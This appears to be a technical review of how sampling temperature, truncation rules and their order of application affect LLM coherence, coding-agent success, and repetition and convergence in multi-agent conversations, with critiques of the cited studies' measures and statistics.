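The differences are much larger with a full vocabulary. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens each rule kept as ten models wrote long stories. They applied temperature before truncation and used the same settings as the example, except that k was 50.

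| Rule | Example, T = 1 | Example, T = 2 | Median in stories, T = 1 | Median in stories, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 3 | 3 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A rule that keeps the same tokens at every temperature can still be unsafe. With one good token and 50,000 bad ones, top-k with k = 50 always admits 49 bad tokens. Sampling would draw one of them about once in 100,000 tokens at T = 1, but about 2% of the time at T = 2, where 89% of 100-token replies would contain at least one.

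### Temperature before or after truncation

Top-p and min-p keep more tokens at high temperature only if the software applies temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, it selects tokens using their probabilities at T = 1, and temperature only redistributes probability among the tokens kept.

At T = 2 with top-p 0.9, the fishing agent's behavior depends on whether the sampler applies temperature or truncation first. If it applies temperature first, the agent answers "12" about 12% of the time and an unrelated word about 3% of the time. If it applies truncation first, the agent answers "10" 62% of the time and "9" the other 38%. If the agent's sustainable share is 10 tons, it sometimes overfishes with temperature first but never with truncation first, although a methods section could describe both setups as "temperature 2, top-p 0.9".

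Popular programs for running models apply temperature and truncation in different orders. Roush and colleagues report that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp truncates first.

Roush and colleagues tested the order of temperature and truncation on four models, using another model to score the quality of long stories from 1 to 10. At temperature 2, min-p scored 2.6 with temperature first and 4.6 with truncation first, which matched its score at temperature 1. Putting truncation first raised top-p's score only from 1.0 to 2.7, because even at temperature 1 top-p keeps much of the tail of unlikely tokens at uncertain points. Top-k scored 1.4 in either order. Under min-p, therefore, much of the damage came from the extra tokens that high temperature let in, and little came from the added randomness among good tokens.

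### Where models start to break down

The temperature at which text becomes incoherent varies between models. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and ten-option multiple-choice questions. Without truncation, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 17 to 38 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 for six models, and by at most 10 points for the other seven.

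Most of the lost answers were unfinished or unreadable. In the six fragile models, the share of replies that hit the length limit or gave no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. Coherent replies can also hit the limit if they are long, so La Rosa had another model label a sample of replies without being shown their temperature. Of the sampled Llama-3.1 replies that hit the limit, it labelled all those at T = 1.3 degenerate and all those at T = 0.7 coherent but unfinished.

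On the mathematics problems, the grading software recorded many incoherent replies as ordinary wrong answers, because incoherent text usually contains a number somewhere. A lenient parser in a simulation would misclassify incoherent text in much the same way.

Training affects how well a model tolerates high temperature. Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B start from the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet Llama lost 38 points and Hermes lost 19. At T = 1.3, every truncation rule improved accuracy in the four fragile models La Rosa tested them on. In the six robust models he tested, no rule did better than plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. Each test had only 50 questions, so a gain of up to 9 points could have gone undetected.

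### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that, besides offering protection at high temperatures, min-p improved both the quality and the variety of text, and that human readers preferred it. In their clearest example, the next word in a sentence about rainbows should be "light". The model gives that word a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. Truncation raises the latter to 38.2% with top-p and 80.9% with min-p.

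In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found that the original min-p paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. They then made 12 comparisons that included those ratings, using only the settings meant to give more varied text. Min-p scored significantly higher in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, it did so in only one, which compared its quality with that of sampling without truncation at T = 3.

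The original human study had also applied temperature after truncation. In that order, top-p does not keep more low-probability tokens as temperature rises, so the study could not have shown min-p's main advantage over top-p. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a new study that applied temperature before truncation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large sweep on the mathematics problems, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. When every rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. This is strong evidence against a general advantage. It is weaker evidence about how min-p compares at a fixed high temperature, because each rule could reach its best score at a low one. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the original data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, where every rule produces worse text than at ordinary temperatures.

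### Coding agents at temperature 2

Roush and colleagues tested agents whose earlier output stays in their context, which is closer to a long simulation than answering a single question. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. Each agent read files, ran commands and edited code for up to 250 or 500 steps, and solved a problem only if its changes passed the project's tests.

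The team tested every rule on the same problems with the same agent software. At T = 1, the rules performed about equally well. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the Qwen models, solved 33–37% of 100 problems with each rule. The table gives the share solved at T = 2. After seeing the first results, the team drew 100 new problems and fixed the test plan before running them, but did not include top-k in this second test.

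| Model and problems | Top-p 0.9 | Top-k 50 | Top-H | Min-p 0.1 | Top-nσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, original 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fresh 100 | 0% | not run | 0% | 18% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fresh 100 | 0% | not run | 0% | 47% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fresh 100 | 0% | not run | 0% | 35% | 53% |

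*Top-H Decoding* (2025) criticises top-p for admitting very improbable tokens at high temperature. Top-H limits the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the tokens it keeps, but that limit loosens as temperature rises, and Top-H agents solved nothing at T = 2 either.

The agents failed because they could not write valid commands. One stray character can make a command unreadable. At T = 2, the software ended the failing agents' attempts after 3 to 9 steps. At T = 1.5, top-k agents made an average of 15 malformed commands per attempt, compared with 6.6 for top-p agents and 0.08 for top-nσ agents. Agents that only talk to one another don't have to write valid commands, so stray tokens might damage their text without stopping the run.

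Three members of the team, including Roush and Nguyen, also worked on the original min-p paper, but the rule that did best here came from a different group. The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because the problems were fresh and were checked with the projects' own tests, but it may not hold for every model. With Gemma-4-31B, all the rules performed about equally at T = 1.5, apparently because the model's probabilities stay concentrated when the temperature rises. Even at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step.

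Top-nσ prevented incoherence much better than it prevented repetition. When ten models had to write 16,000-token stories, every top-nσ story ended in a loop at T = 1, and 71% still did at T = 2. Under top-p, the share of stories that looped fell from 95% to zero, but only because the text was nonsense from the start. Top-nσ keeps only one token at about half of all steps, so temperature cannot change the choice at those steps.

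Forcing the truncation rule to keep at least two tokens cut looping at T = 2 from 75% to 2% in a test on eight models. The same change raised the coding agents' malformed commands from 0.06 to 9.6 per attempt, because it allowed a second token even where only one was valid.

The evidence on whether long inputs make high temperature more harmful is mixed. When models had to find facts hidden in novels, all the sampling rules did about equally well at T = 1. At T = 1.5 with a million tokens of text, models found 75% of the facts with top-nσ, 59% with top-p and 48% without truncation, and the gap was smaller with shorter texts. But when models had to continue a novel, the gap in quality between the rules did not grow with the length of the text they had read. A long history may therefore make high temperature riskier for an agent that has to recall an exact figure than for one that only has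 to continue a conversation.

### What a stated temperature leaves out

The effect of a given temperature depends on the truncation rule, its setting and the order of operations, so a temperature reported without them is ambiguous. Qwen3.5-27B at T = 2 solved 62% of the fresh problems under one rule and none under another. These details are easy to leave out because software often sets them by default. For example, llama.cpp's server applies top-k, top-p and min-p together unless the user changes them. Roush and colleagues tested that combination at T = 2 on long structured writing, and it scored 8% with temperature applied first and 22% with truncation applied first. The order matters less at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa found that reversing it changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1.0.

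## How agents that read one another's output settle into patterns

A loop inside a single reply ends when the reply does, but the simulation software then puts that reply into other agents' prompts, where it can start the same loop again. Agents can therefore pick up patterns they would not have started themselves. Small preferences also build up, because each agent works from text that earlier agents have already shifted in the same direction.

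### Three levels of repetition

Repetition loops can occur within a message or across rounds. Within a message, an agent may repeat tokens, writing "the lake the lake the lake" until it reaches the output limit. Across rounds, agents may repeat whole messages, even though each message reads normally on its own. In semantic narrowing, agents repeat the same content in different words.

Detecting repetition across rounds requires comparing each message with more than the one just before it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Ko and Geiping (2026) in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describes models that repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended up alternating between two versions. Comparing each message only with the previous one would show a change every time.

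### The chance of an exact copy

Suppose every message in a simulation is 50 tokens long, and an agent that has just read one copies each token with probability 0.99 at T = 1. An exact copy needs 50 such tokens in a row, so its probability is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each token has only one alternative, the odds of copying it are 99 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 9,801 to 1, and the probability of an exact copy of the message rises to about 0.995. On average, the first altered message arrives after 2.5 messages at T = 1 and after nearly 200 at T = 0.5. The gap is this large because a difference of one percentage point per token compounds over the 50 tokens in each message and over every round. The example assumes a fixed copying probability, but self-reinforcement would raise it as copies accumulate.

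### Where copies survive

How long a repeated message lasts also depends on how much history the agents see. In the simplest design, each of two agents sees only the other's latest message. If one agent then writes something else, the repeated message is no longer in either agent's prompt, and it can return only if the model happens to generate it again.

A short history buffer puts the last few messages into each prompt. With a buffer of four, one new message still leaves three copies of the old one for the next agent to read. The old message disappears only after four messages in a row that do not copy it. If q is the chance that a message is not an exact copy and k is the length of the buffer, the average wait is

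(q⁻ᵏ − 1) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.395, the value at T = 1, the wait is 2.5 messages for k = 1 and about 66 for k = 4. The second figure is probably too high, because it assumes that one old copy in the buffer is as easy to copy as four. Even so, a buffer leaves several chances to copy the message again after each failure.

A retrieval memory, like the one in *Generative Agents*, keeps every message, so an old one can return much later. Suppose that in month 40 the fishing agents stop sending their usual message about monitoring the lake. In month 70, one of them proposes counting the fish, and the memory search puts several of the old monitoring messages back in the prompt because they are relevant. A higher temperature in month 70 would make an exact copy less likely that month, but it would not remove anything from the memory, so deleting duplicates would help more.

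Some designs also have the model summarise old messages to save space. A summary keeps the content of those messages but not their wording, so it can stop agents from repeating whole messages while still leading them to repeat the same ideas.

### When the wording changes and the content stays

Changing one word ends exact repetition, but the message often still means the same thing. At most points in a speech about the lake, the other likely words are near-synonyms, such as "watching" for "monitoring".

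To see what this implies for temperature, split the 1% chance of departing from the old message into two parts. Let tokens that keep the meaning have a probability of 0.0099, and let tokens that take the message somewhere new have 0.0001. Applying the temperature rule to all three options and multiplying over 50 tokens gives the following:

| T | Message copied exactly | Content unchanged |
|---|---|---|
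| 0.5 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 61% | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 63% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 1.5 nearly eliminates exact copying, but the content still stays the same nine times out of ten. After ten rounds at T = 1, the chance that every copy has been exact is below 1%, while the chance that the content has never changed is still 95%. A researcher who counted only repeated sentences would wrongly conclude that a temperature of 1 had stopped the repetition.

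The content starts to change at T = 2, but at that temperature the agents may be producing nonsense rather than new ideas.

The distinction between wording and meaning is artificial, and it fits speeches better than decisions. When an agent in a fishing simulation writes the size of its catch, replacing "10" with "15" changes only one token but the whole meaning. Temperature can therefore change an agent's moves substantially while having little effect on the content of its conversation.

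### Two models with no task

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) reports a minimal experiment in which Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B each read only the other's latest output. Both were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and neither received a task. The researchers ran 50 conversations from 50 opening sentences, drawn from novels, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and GPT-4o. Each conversation lasted 25 turns, or 50 outputs. They set the temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.95, and limited each output to 50 new tokens.

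The researchers read the 50 conversations and judged that 35 fell into repetition, some early and others only in the last few turns. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended with "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by the same sentence about the local pharmacy, post office, library and bank. A test for identical sentences would miss this repetition because the place changes each time. Some of the 15 conversations that did not get stuck jumped abruptly to computer code, lists or numbers.

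This result shows that a temperature of 0.7 does not prevent loops, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents would fall into them. Base models have no instruction to keep them on a subject, and a model that sees only 50 tokens of a list is likely to continue the list. Maiti and colleagues also kept the temperature fixed, so their 70% rate does not show whether a higher setting would have helped.

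### Fifty retellings of the same text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts down chains of 50 model calls, each of which received only the previous version. Each model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used six models and 20 human-written starting texts, with five chains for each combination, at a temperature of 0.8 and top-p of 0.95. At every step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

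One starting text was a furious message to a former friend about military service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was still a quarrel about Vietnam. The chain with prompts to take inspiration from the text ended in an essay on authentic relationships, and the chain with prompts to continue the text ended in a tribute to a dead friend.

The team called an end state that draws in texts from different starting points an attractor. To measure it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

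final = I + s × initial

Differences between the starting texts persist in full if s is 1 and have no effect on the prediction if s is 0. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s), the value at which a text is predicted to end where it started. Suppose that for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. A text that starts at −0.8 is then predicted to end at 0.24, and one that starts at 0.9 to end at 0.58. The attractor's position is 0.5 and its strength is 0.8.

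Attractors were strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Another experiment, with Llama 3 8B, varied only how much change the instruction allowed, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced stronger attractors for every property except length. Mistral 7B also sometimes repeated itself within a message, filling very long continuations with hashtags, which the team removed before the main analysis.

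Perez and colleagues also varied the temperature, but only for Llama 3 8B. Higher temperatures appeared to strengthen the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, and made no clear difference when it continued the text. If randomness simply kept a chain from settling, higher temperatures would have weakened the attractors. The team suggests that raising the temperature loosens the constraints of a tight instruction, much as giving a freer instruction does.

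A small loss of fidelity at each step would be enough to draw a text towards the model's usual tone. Suppose each rephrasing keeps 99% of the distance between the text's tone and the model's usual one. After 50 rephrasings, 61% of the original distance remains, so the attractor's strength is 0.39. If a higher temperature lowers the share kept to 98%, only 36% remains and the strength rises to 0.64, because the extra randomness reduces the original text's influence.

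The result calls for caution because it comes from one small model and a visual reading of a graph. Another reason is that strength, as defined here, measures how little a chain's end state depends on its start, not how narrow that end state is. A chain that finished at random values would also have a slope near zero, so some of the apparent increase could be scatter.

### Debates between models

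Ko and Geiping tested newer models in a setup closer to an agent simulation. Two agents debated one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns. One was told to support the proposal and the other to oppose it. Seven models debated copies of themselves and also debated one another in 17 pairings. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only a copy of itself, and for only ten turns. The paper does not state the temperature or truncation rule, and it does not report any comparison between temperatures.

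The debates became friendlier as they went on. A judge model's average score for agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, and its average score for rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The debates also became repetitive, in ways that depended on the model. In the transcripts that Ko and Geiping describe, Nemotron repeated slogans word for word across turns, while GPT-4.1 nano produced near-identical paraphrases of one paragraph about responsible citizenship. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped debating school uniforms and took turns praising each other's dedication.

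To compare where the debates ended, the researchers converted each final message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic. They conclude that each model settles into a region of its own, partly because a separation score exceeded 1 for all eight models. The score divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages around their own centre. But that average distance always breaks down as

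d² = W_A + W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where W is each model's spread and μ its centre. Dividing by W_A can never give less than 1, even when the two sets of messages are thoroughly mixed. A second score in the paper's appendix measures the rival's messages from the model's centre and so leaves out the first term. It falls below 1 for four of the eight models, which means that the nearest rival's messages lay closer to the model's centre, on average, than its own did.

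Other results support a weaker version of the conclusion. In a two-dimensional projection, final messages clustered by model slightly more than they would with random labels, and did not cluster by topic. For a selection of models, three repeated runs ended similarly. The separation between models also remained when both agents were neutral discussants, so the assigned roles did not cause it. But if the models ran on their providers' default settings, those defaults may have differed, and some of the apparent difference between models could come from decoding.

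When different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku moved the least of any model, about 27% of the way from its usual end point towards its partner's, and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved the furthest, at 67%, but it had only one partner.

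The debates narrowed more clearly in wording than in meaning. Vocabulary became less varied, and the overlap between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, on a scale where 1 is identical text. For Grok and Claude it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. Similarity of meaning stayed flat or fell, and the debates kept drifting away from their original topics. Kong and colleagues found the reverse in their longer runs, where vocabulary grew and meaning became slightly less varied. Relying on a single measure of repetition could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the two studies.

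### What could hold a pattern in place

Patterns like these could come from a model's training, from imitation of the partner or from a lack of new input. These explanations can all be true at once, but each would lead us to expect temperature to have a different effect.

| Explanation | Effect of a higher temperature | What should change the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Model-specific training | More scatter around the same end state | A different model |
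| Imitation of the partner | Fewer exact copies, and runs that settle in different places | A different partner or a shorter history |
| Lack of new input | New wording with little new content | Outside events or information |

Training is the explanation for these patterns with the most direct support. Perez and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning moved the attractors for length and difficulty. Ko and Geiping's repeated runs also support this explanation, because pure imitation would amplify whatever happened to come up early, so each run should end differently.

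Imitation is still needed to explain the mixed debates, where models picked up habits they showed less when talking to themselves. It can also work together with training. Ko and Geiping recount a 2025 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols from a very small vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth. In that case, imitation would be amplifying warmth that came from training. A higher temperature might delay this by varying the replies, but it would not remove the bias that each reply adds.

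The temperature result from Perez and colleagues also fits a mixture of imitation and the model's own tendencies. Rephrasing is a form of close imitation. A higher temperature seems to have weakened it, and the texts then moved towards what the model tends to write. An experimenter who raises the temperature to stop agents from repeating one another may therefore get conversations that vary more from line to line but depend more on the model and less on the opening situation.

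Lack of new input is the least tested explanation. All three experiments ran without new outside information, so they don't show how much it would have helped. Sampling cannot easily replace such information, because a random draw can change how an agent talks about the lake but cannot supply facts about the lake that are missing from the prompt. A simulation normally provides some new information through the state of the game, but this can stop when the agents do well. If the five fishing agents keep to 10 tons each, for example, every month begins with the same full lake.

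## What happens when temperature is varied in long multi-agent runs

Kong and colleagues ran the same three-agent conversation at T = 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2. Within a run, the agents generally moved furthest from their opening at the middle settings, as expected if low temperature causes loops and high temperature causes incoherence. But no setting clearly improved on the standard 0.9, where the conversations still narrowed, and separate runs at temperature 0 differed from one another more than this simple explanation would suggest.

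### Sixty conversations at five temperatures

The agents had no task. Each agent's prompt gave its name, listed the other agents and stated that the agent existed "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The agents acted in random order each round. A separate model classified each message. If a message was meant for other agents, the software passed it to them and they replied. Each prompt also included the most recent rounds and older messages retrieved from a long-term memory.

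The main runs lasted 1,000 rounds and all used T = 0.9. For the temperature sweep, the team ran shorter conversations of 200 rounds with four models: Phi-4, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They ran each model three times at each of five temperatures, for 60 runs in total. The paper lists a default temperature and a limit of 200 tokens per message but doesn't state a truncation rule, which matters most at T = 2.

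### How far, how different and how broad

Both of the paper's distance measures compare the embeddings of ten-round blocks, written e_w for block w. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Within-run diversity is the distance between a block and the first block of the same run:

1 − cos(e_w, e₁)

Within-run diversity measures how far a run has moved from its opening, not how many subjects it covers. Suppose the fishing agents begin by discussing quotas. If they are still discussing quotas in round 200, this distance is close to 0. If they switch to boat repairs in round 11 and never change the subject again, the distance rises and stays high, although the conversation is just as stuck on one subject.

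Cross-run diversity compares separate runs of the same model at the same temperature. For runs i and j, the distance in block w is

1 − cos(e_{i,w}, e_{j,w})

With three runs, the score is the average distance between two runs, taken over all three pairs. It is low if every run ends up discussing the same things, even if each one has moved far from its opening.

The Vendi score measures how broad a set of texts is without comparing it to an opening or to another run. For m texts, the embeddings (each scaled to length 1) form the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ of XXᵀ/m add up to 1, and the normalised score is

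V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ) / m

The exponential is the effective number of different meanings, and dividing it by the number of texts, m, gives a score between 1/m and 1. Ten texts with identical embeddings score 0.1. If five texts share one meaning and the other five share an unrelated one, two eigenvalues equal 0.5 and the score is 0.2. Ten unrelated texts score 1.

Kong and colleagues used this score to measure the slight fall in spread in their 1,000-round runs. Averaged over many draws of ten 16-token snippets, it fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third, or from about 7.2 effective meanings to 7.0. The team found a larger decline when they measured spread without embeddings. They fitted a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and calculated how many topics each block effectively covered. The number fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds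 to 1.6 in the last 100, and it fell in all 60 versions of the model that they fitted. The narrowing at T = 0.9 is therefore not just a product of the embedding model.

### More words and less movement

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary enormously and reduced both measures of distance. Kong and colleagues give figures for the two ends of the range for two of the models:

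| Model | Vocabulary at T = 2 compared with T = 0 | Within-run diversity, T = 0 | Within-run diversity, T = 2 | Cross-run diversity, T = 0 | Cross-run diversity, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 36 times as large | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | about 21 times as large | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

At T = 0, a typical block of a Phi-4 run was 0.15 from the run's opening, while separate runs were 0.45 apart. Each run stayed fairly close to where it began, but the runs began in different places or soon moved apart. A researcher who read only one transcript would have thought the model's conversations were less varied than a comparison of three would suggest. At T = 2, both distances fell almost to zero.

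Kong and colleagues describe the results at intermediate temperatures in words. Within-run diversity followed a rough inverted U, and conversations generally moved furthest from their opening at intermediate temperatures. They suggest that moderate randomness helps agents find new directions while keeping the text coherent enough to develop them, but they present this as a description of the pattern, not an established mechanism. Cross-run diversity depended more on the model. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, runs differed more from one another at temperature 0 than at some higher temperatures.

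The transcripts show agents' writing losing coherence at high temperatures. By round 2 of a run at T = 2, a Phi-4 agent was writing "hypothetical elic operatives Celest models elect pang identifier 16 termed Pentagon". A DeepSeek-V3 agent in round 187 still had some grammar, and described a "voice a helix of quiet static breathing glyphs". These samples make the growth in vocabulary much less impressive, because the measure counts every new fragment as a new word.

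Evidence about low temperatures is less direct. The account of the temperature sweep doesn't include a count of repetition loops, and a low within-run distance could mean either that agents were looping or that they sensibly stayed on one subject. The paper does give a reason to expect more copying at low temperature. The team fed transcripts back through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 places where parts of the model retrieved an earlier sequence. On average, the continuation that matched the earlier text scored 3.92 points higher than comparable alternatives. At T = 1, this lead makes the matching continuation about 50 times as likely as an alternative. Sampling divides the lead by the temperature, so the ratio is about 2,500 at T = 0.5 and about 7 at T = 2. These figures come from one small model and an average lead, so they show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

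### Whether nonsense is narrow

The low distances at T = 2 may reflect text that was nonsense almost from the start, rather than a conversation that narrowed. Phi-4's text was already nonsense by round 2, so the first ten rounds, which serve as the reference point, were largely nonsense too. A within-run distance of 0.02 means that the later nonsense resembled the earlier nonsense.

The way the team represents a block could also make random text look uniform. In the main runs, a ten-round block contained about 70 messages. Suppose any two nonsense messages have a cosine of 0.3, whether they come from the same block or not, so single messages are 0.7 apart. If a block's embedding is roughly the average of the embeddings of its n messages, the cosine between two blocks is

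0.3n / (1 + 0.3(n − 1))

With n = 70 this is about 0.97, so the blocks are only 0.03 apart, which is close to the distances measured at T = 2. Averaging removes most of the differences between messages and leaves what they share. Ten of these same messages would have a Vendi score of 0.77, because individual messages differ a good deal. The same text could therefore look extremely narrow by block distance and quite broad by Vendi score. Kong and colleagues plot vocabulary and the two distances for the temperature runs, but not the Vendi score.

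The 0.3 is invented, and a real embedding model does not simply average messages. It might also treat all nonsense as similar because it learned from ordinary text. Kong and colleagues tested whether their distances reflect meaning by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. Pairs that were farther apart tended to be rated less similar, with rank correlations of −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5. But all the blocks came from runs at T = 0.9, so the test supports the measure for coherent conversations and does not show how it behaves on nonsense.

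Another experiment by Kong and colleagues shows that nonsense can also produce large distances. They trained Qwen-7B with a reward for moving away in meaning from its own earlier text and from the other agents. It learned to repeat short, often meaningless sequences that differed from run to run, and cross-run diversity rose by 0.26. They did not count this rise as a real improvement because the text was degenerate. Within-run diversity rose by 0.40 when they measured it from the first ten rounds, but by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant, when they measured it from rounds 11 to 20, so most of the apparent exploration was one early jump. The fall at T = 2 calls for similar caution, because it is better evidence of incoherence than of agents running out of ideas.

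### How far the middle of the range can be trusted

From T = 0 to T = 2, cross-run diversity fell by 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.23 for GPT-4-mini. These falls are probably too large to be chance, even with three runs per setting. Kong and colleagues estimated the sampling error from six extra runs per model under standard conditions. With three runs, the standard error was 0.108 for Phi-4 and 0.046 for GPT-4-mini, so the falls were about four and five times their standard errors, respectively.

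A smaller difference, such as 0.1 in Phi-4's cross-run diversity between T = 0 and T = 0.9, could easily appear even if temperature had no effect. The error bars in the paper's charts make the comparisons look more precise than they are, because they are calculated as if the 20 blocks of each run were independent observations, when neighbouring blocks come from the same conversation and resemble each other. The paper's regressions handle this better by grouping the blocks of each run together.

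In those regressions, none of the changes to decoding, prompts or memory raised either kind of diversity significantly above its baseline. This fits the inverted U, because the standard temperature of 0.9 is in the middle of the tested range. If 0.9 is already near the top of the curve, no other temperature could raise diversity by much. Adjusting temperature is therefore unlikely to fix narrowing, but choosing 0 or 2 could still lower diversity.

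The sweep also covered only 200 rounds. At T = 0.9, distance from the opening had levelled off by the second half of the 1,000-round runs, rising by only about 0.001 per 100 rounds. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted the later level with an average error of 0.06, roughly a third of the average level. Two hundred rounds may therefore be enough to see roughly where an ordinary run is heading. This is less clear at T = 0, because a loop can start late.

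### Narrowing without other agents

The narrowing may have little to do with agents influencing one another. Kong and colleagues ran a single agent that read only its own earlier output, with the same memory and the standard temperature. The distance between its output and the opening rose early and then levelled off, much as it did with three agents. Groups of five behaved similarly, although larger groups used more words. Kong and colleagues varied the temperature only in groups of three, so their results cannot separate its effect on a model that reads its own output from its effect on the exchange between agents.

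Other changes also increased vocabulary without broadening the conversation. A decoding method that steers Llama 3 8B away from what it has already written produced more distinct words, but it gave no reliable gain in within-run diversity and made separate runs more alike. Removing GPT-4-mini's long-term memory also increased the number of distinct words but lowered both kinds of semantic diversity. This counts against long-term memory as the main cause of narrow conversations, since removing it should then have increased diversity. It does not rule out imitation in general, because the agents could still imitate their most recent rounds.

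Lack of new input is another possible cause. The closest test of this injected random material into GPT-4-mini's conversations every 30 rounds. The distances fluctuated, but the agents did not go on to explore more widely. However, agents can mention random material once and then drop it. Relevant news, such as a report that half the fish have died, would give the fishing agents a problem to solve.

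The agents in the temperature sweep had no rules, changing state or consequences to respond to, which limits what the experiment can show about simulations with a task. In a game, these could keep agents on one subject for good reasons or give them new things to discuss. Kong and colleagues gave the agents Reddit questions to discuss when comparing them with human conversations, but kept the standard decoding settings there.

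### Why temperature 0 does not make runs alike

The distance between Phi-4's runs at temperature 0 was 0.45, even though greedy decoding should produce the same output from the same input. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the agents' names and identifiers, which the software changed in every run. The agents used these names to refer to themselves and each other, so the runs differed from the first prompt on, and later rounds could preserve or enlarge the difference. The random speaking order may also have contributed.

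Differences between runs at temperature 0 therefore reflect how sensitive a conversation is to details that should not matter. A team that ran the fishery simulation three times at temperature 0 with the same names and speaking order might get nearly identical results and conclude that the outcome was robust, even though changing one agent's name from "John" to "Kate" could alter it.

Conversations can also vary when the starting instructions stay the same. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user reveal the details of a task, such as writing code or solving a word problem, one at a time. For example, the user asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how many melt. The team repeated each conversation, scored the answers from 0 to 100, and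 defined unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores for the same task.

In the main experiment, run at T = 1, average performance across 15 models was 39% lower when the details arrived gradually than when the models received the whole task at once. Most of the loss came from unreliability, which more than doubled. The models tended to guess before they had the information they needed, then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers in later turns.

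Laban and colleagues then varied the temperatures of the assistant and the simulated user separately, testing all nine combinations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows unreliability with the assistant's temperature at 0 and at 1.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini, assistant at T = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, assistant at T = 0 | GPT-4o, assistant at T = 1 | GPT-4o, assistant at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
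| Gradual, user at T = 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Gradual, user at T = 0.5 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 31.8 |
| Gradual, user at T = 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

When the model received the whole task at once, lowering its temperature to 0 cut unreliability by more than half for GPT-4o-mini and by 84% for GPT-4o. When it received the task gradually over a conversation, the same change cut GPT-4o's unreliability by only 17% to 22%. Laban and colleagues report no improvement for GPT-4o-mini in these conversations at any user temperature, but their figures show that its unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5 when the user's temperature was also 0. It rose at the other two user temperatures.

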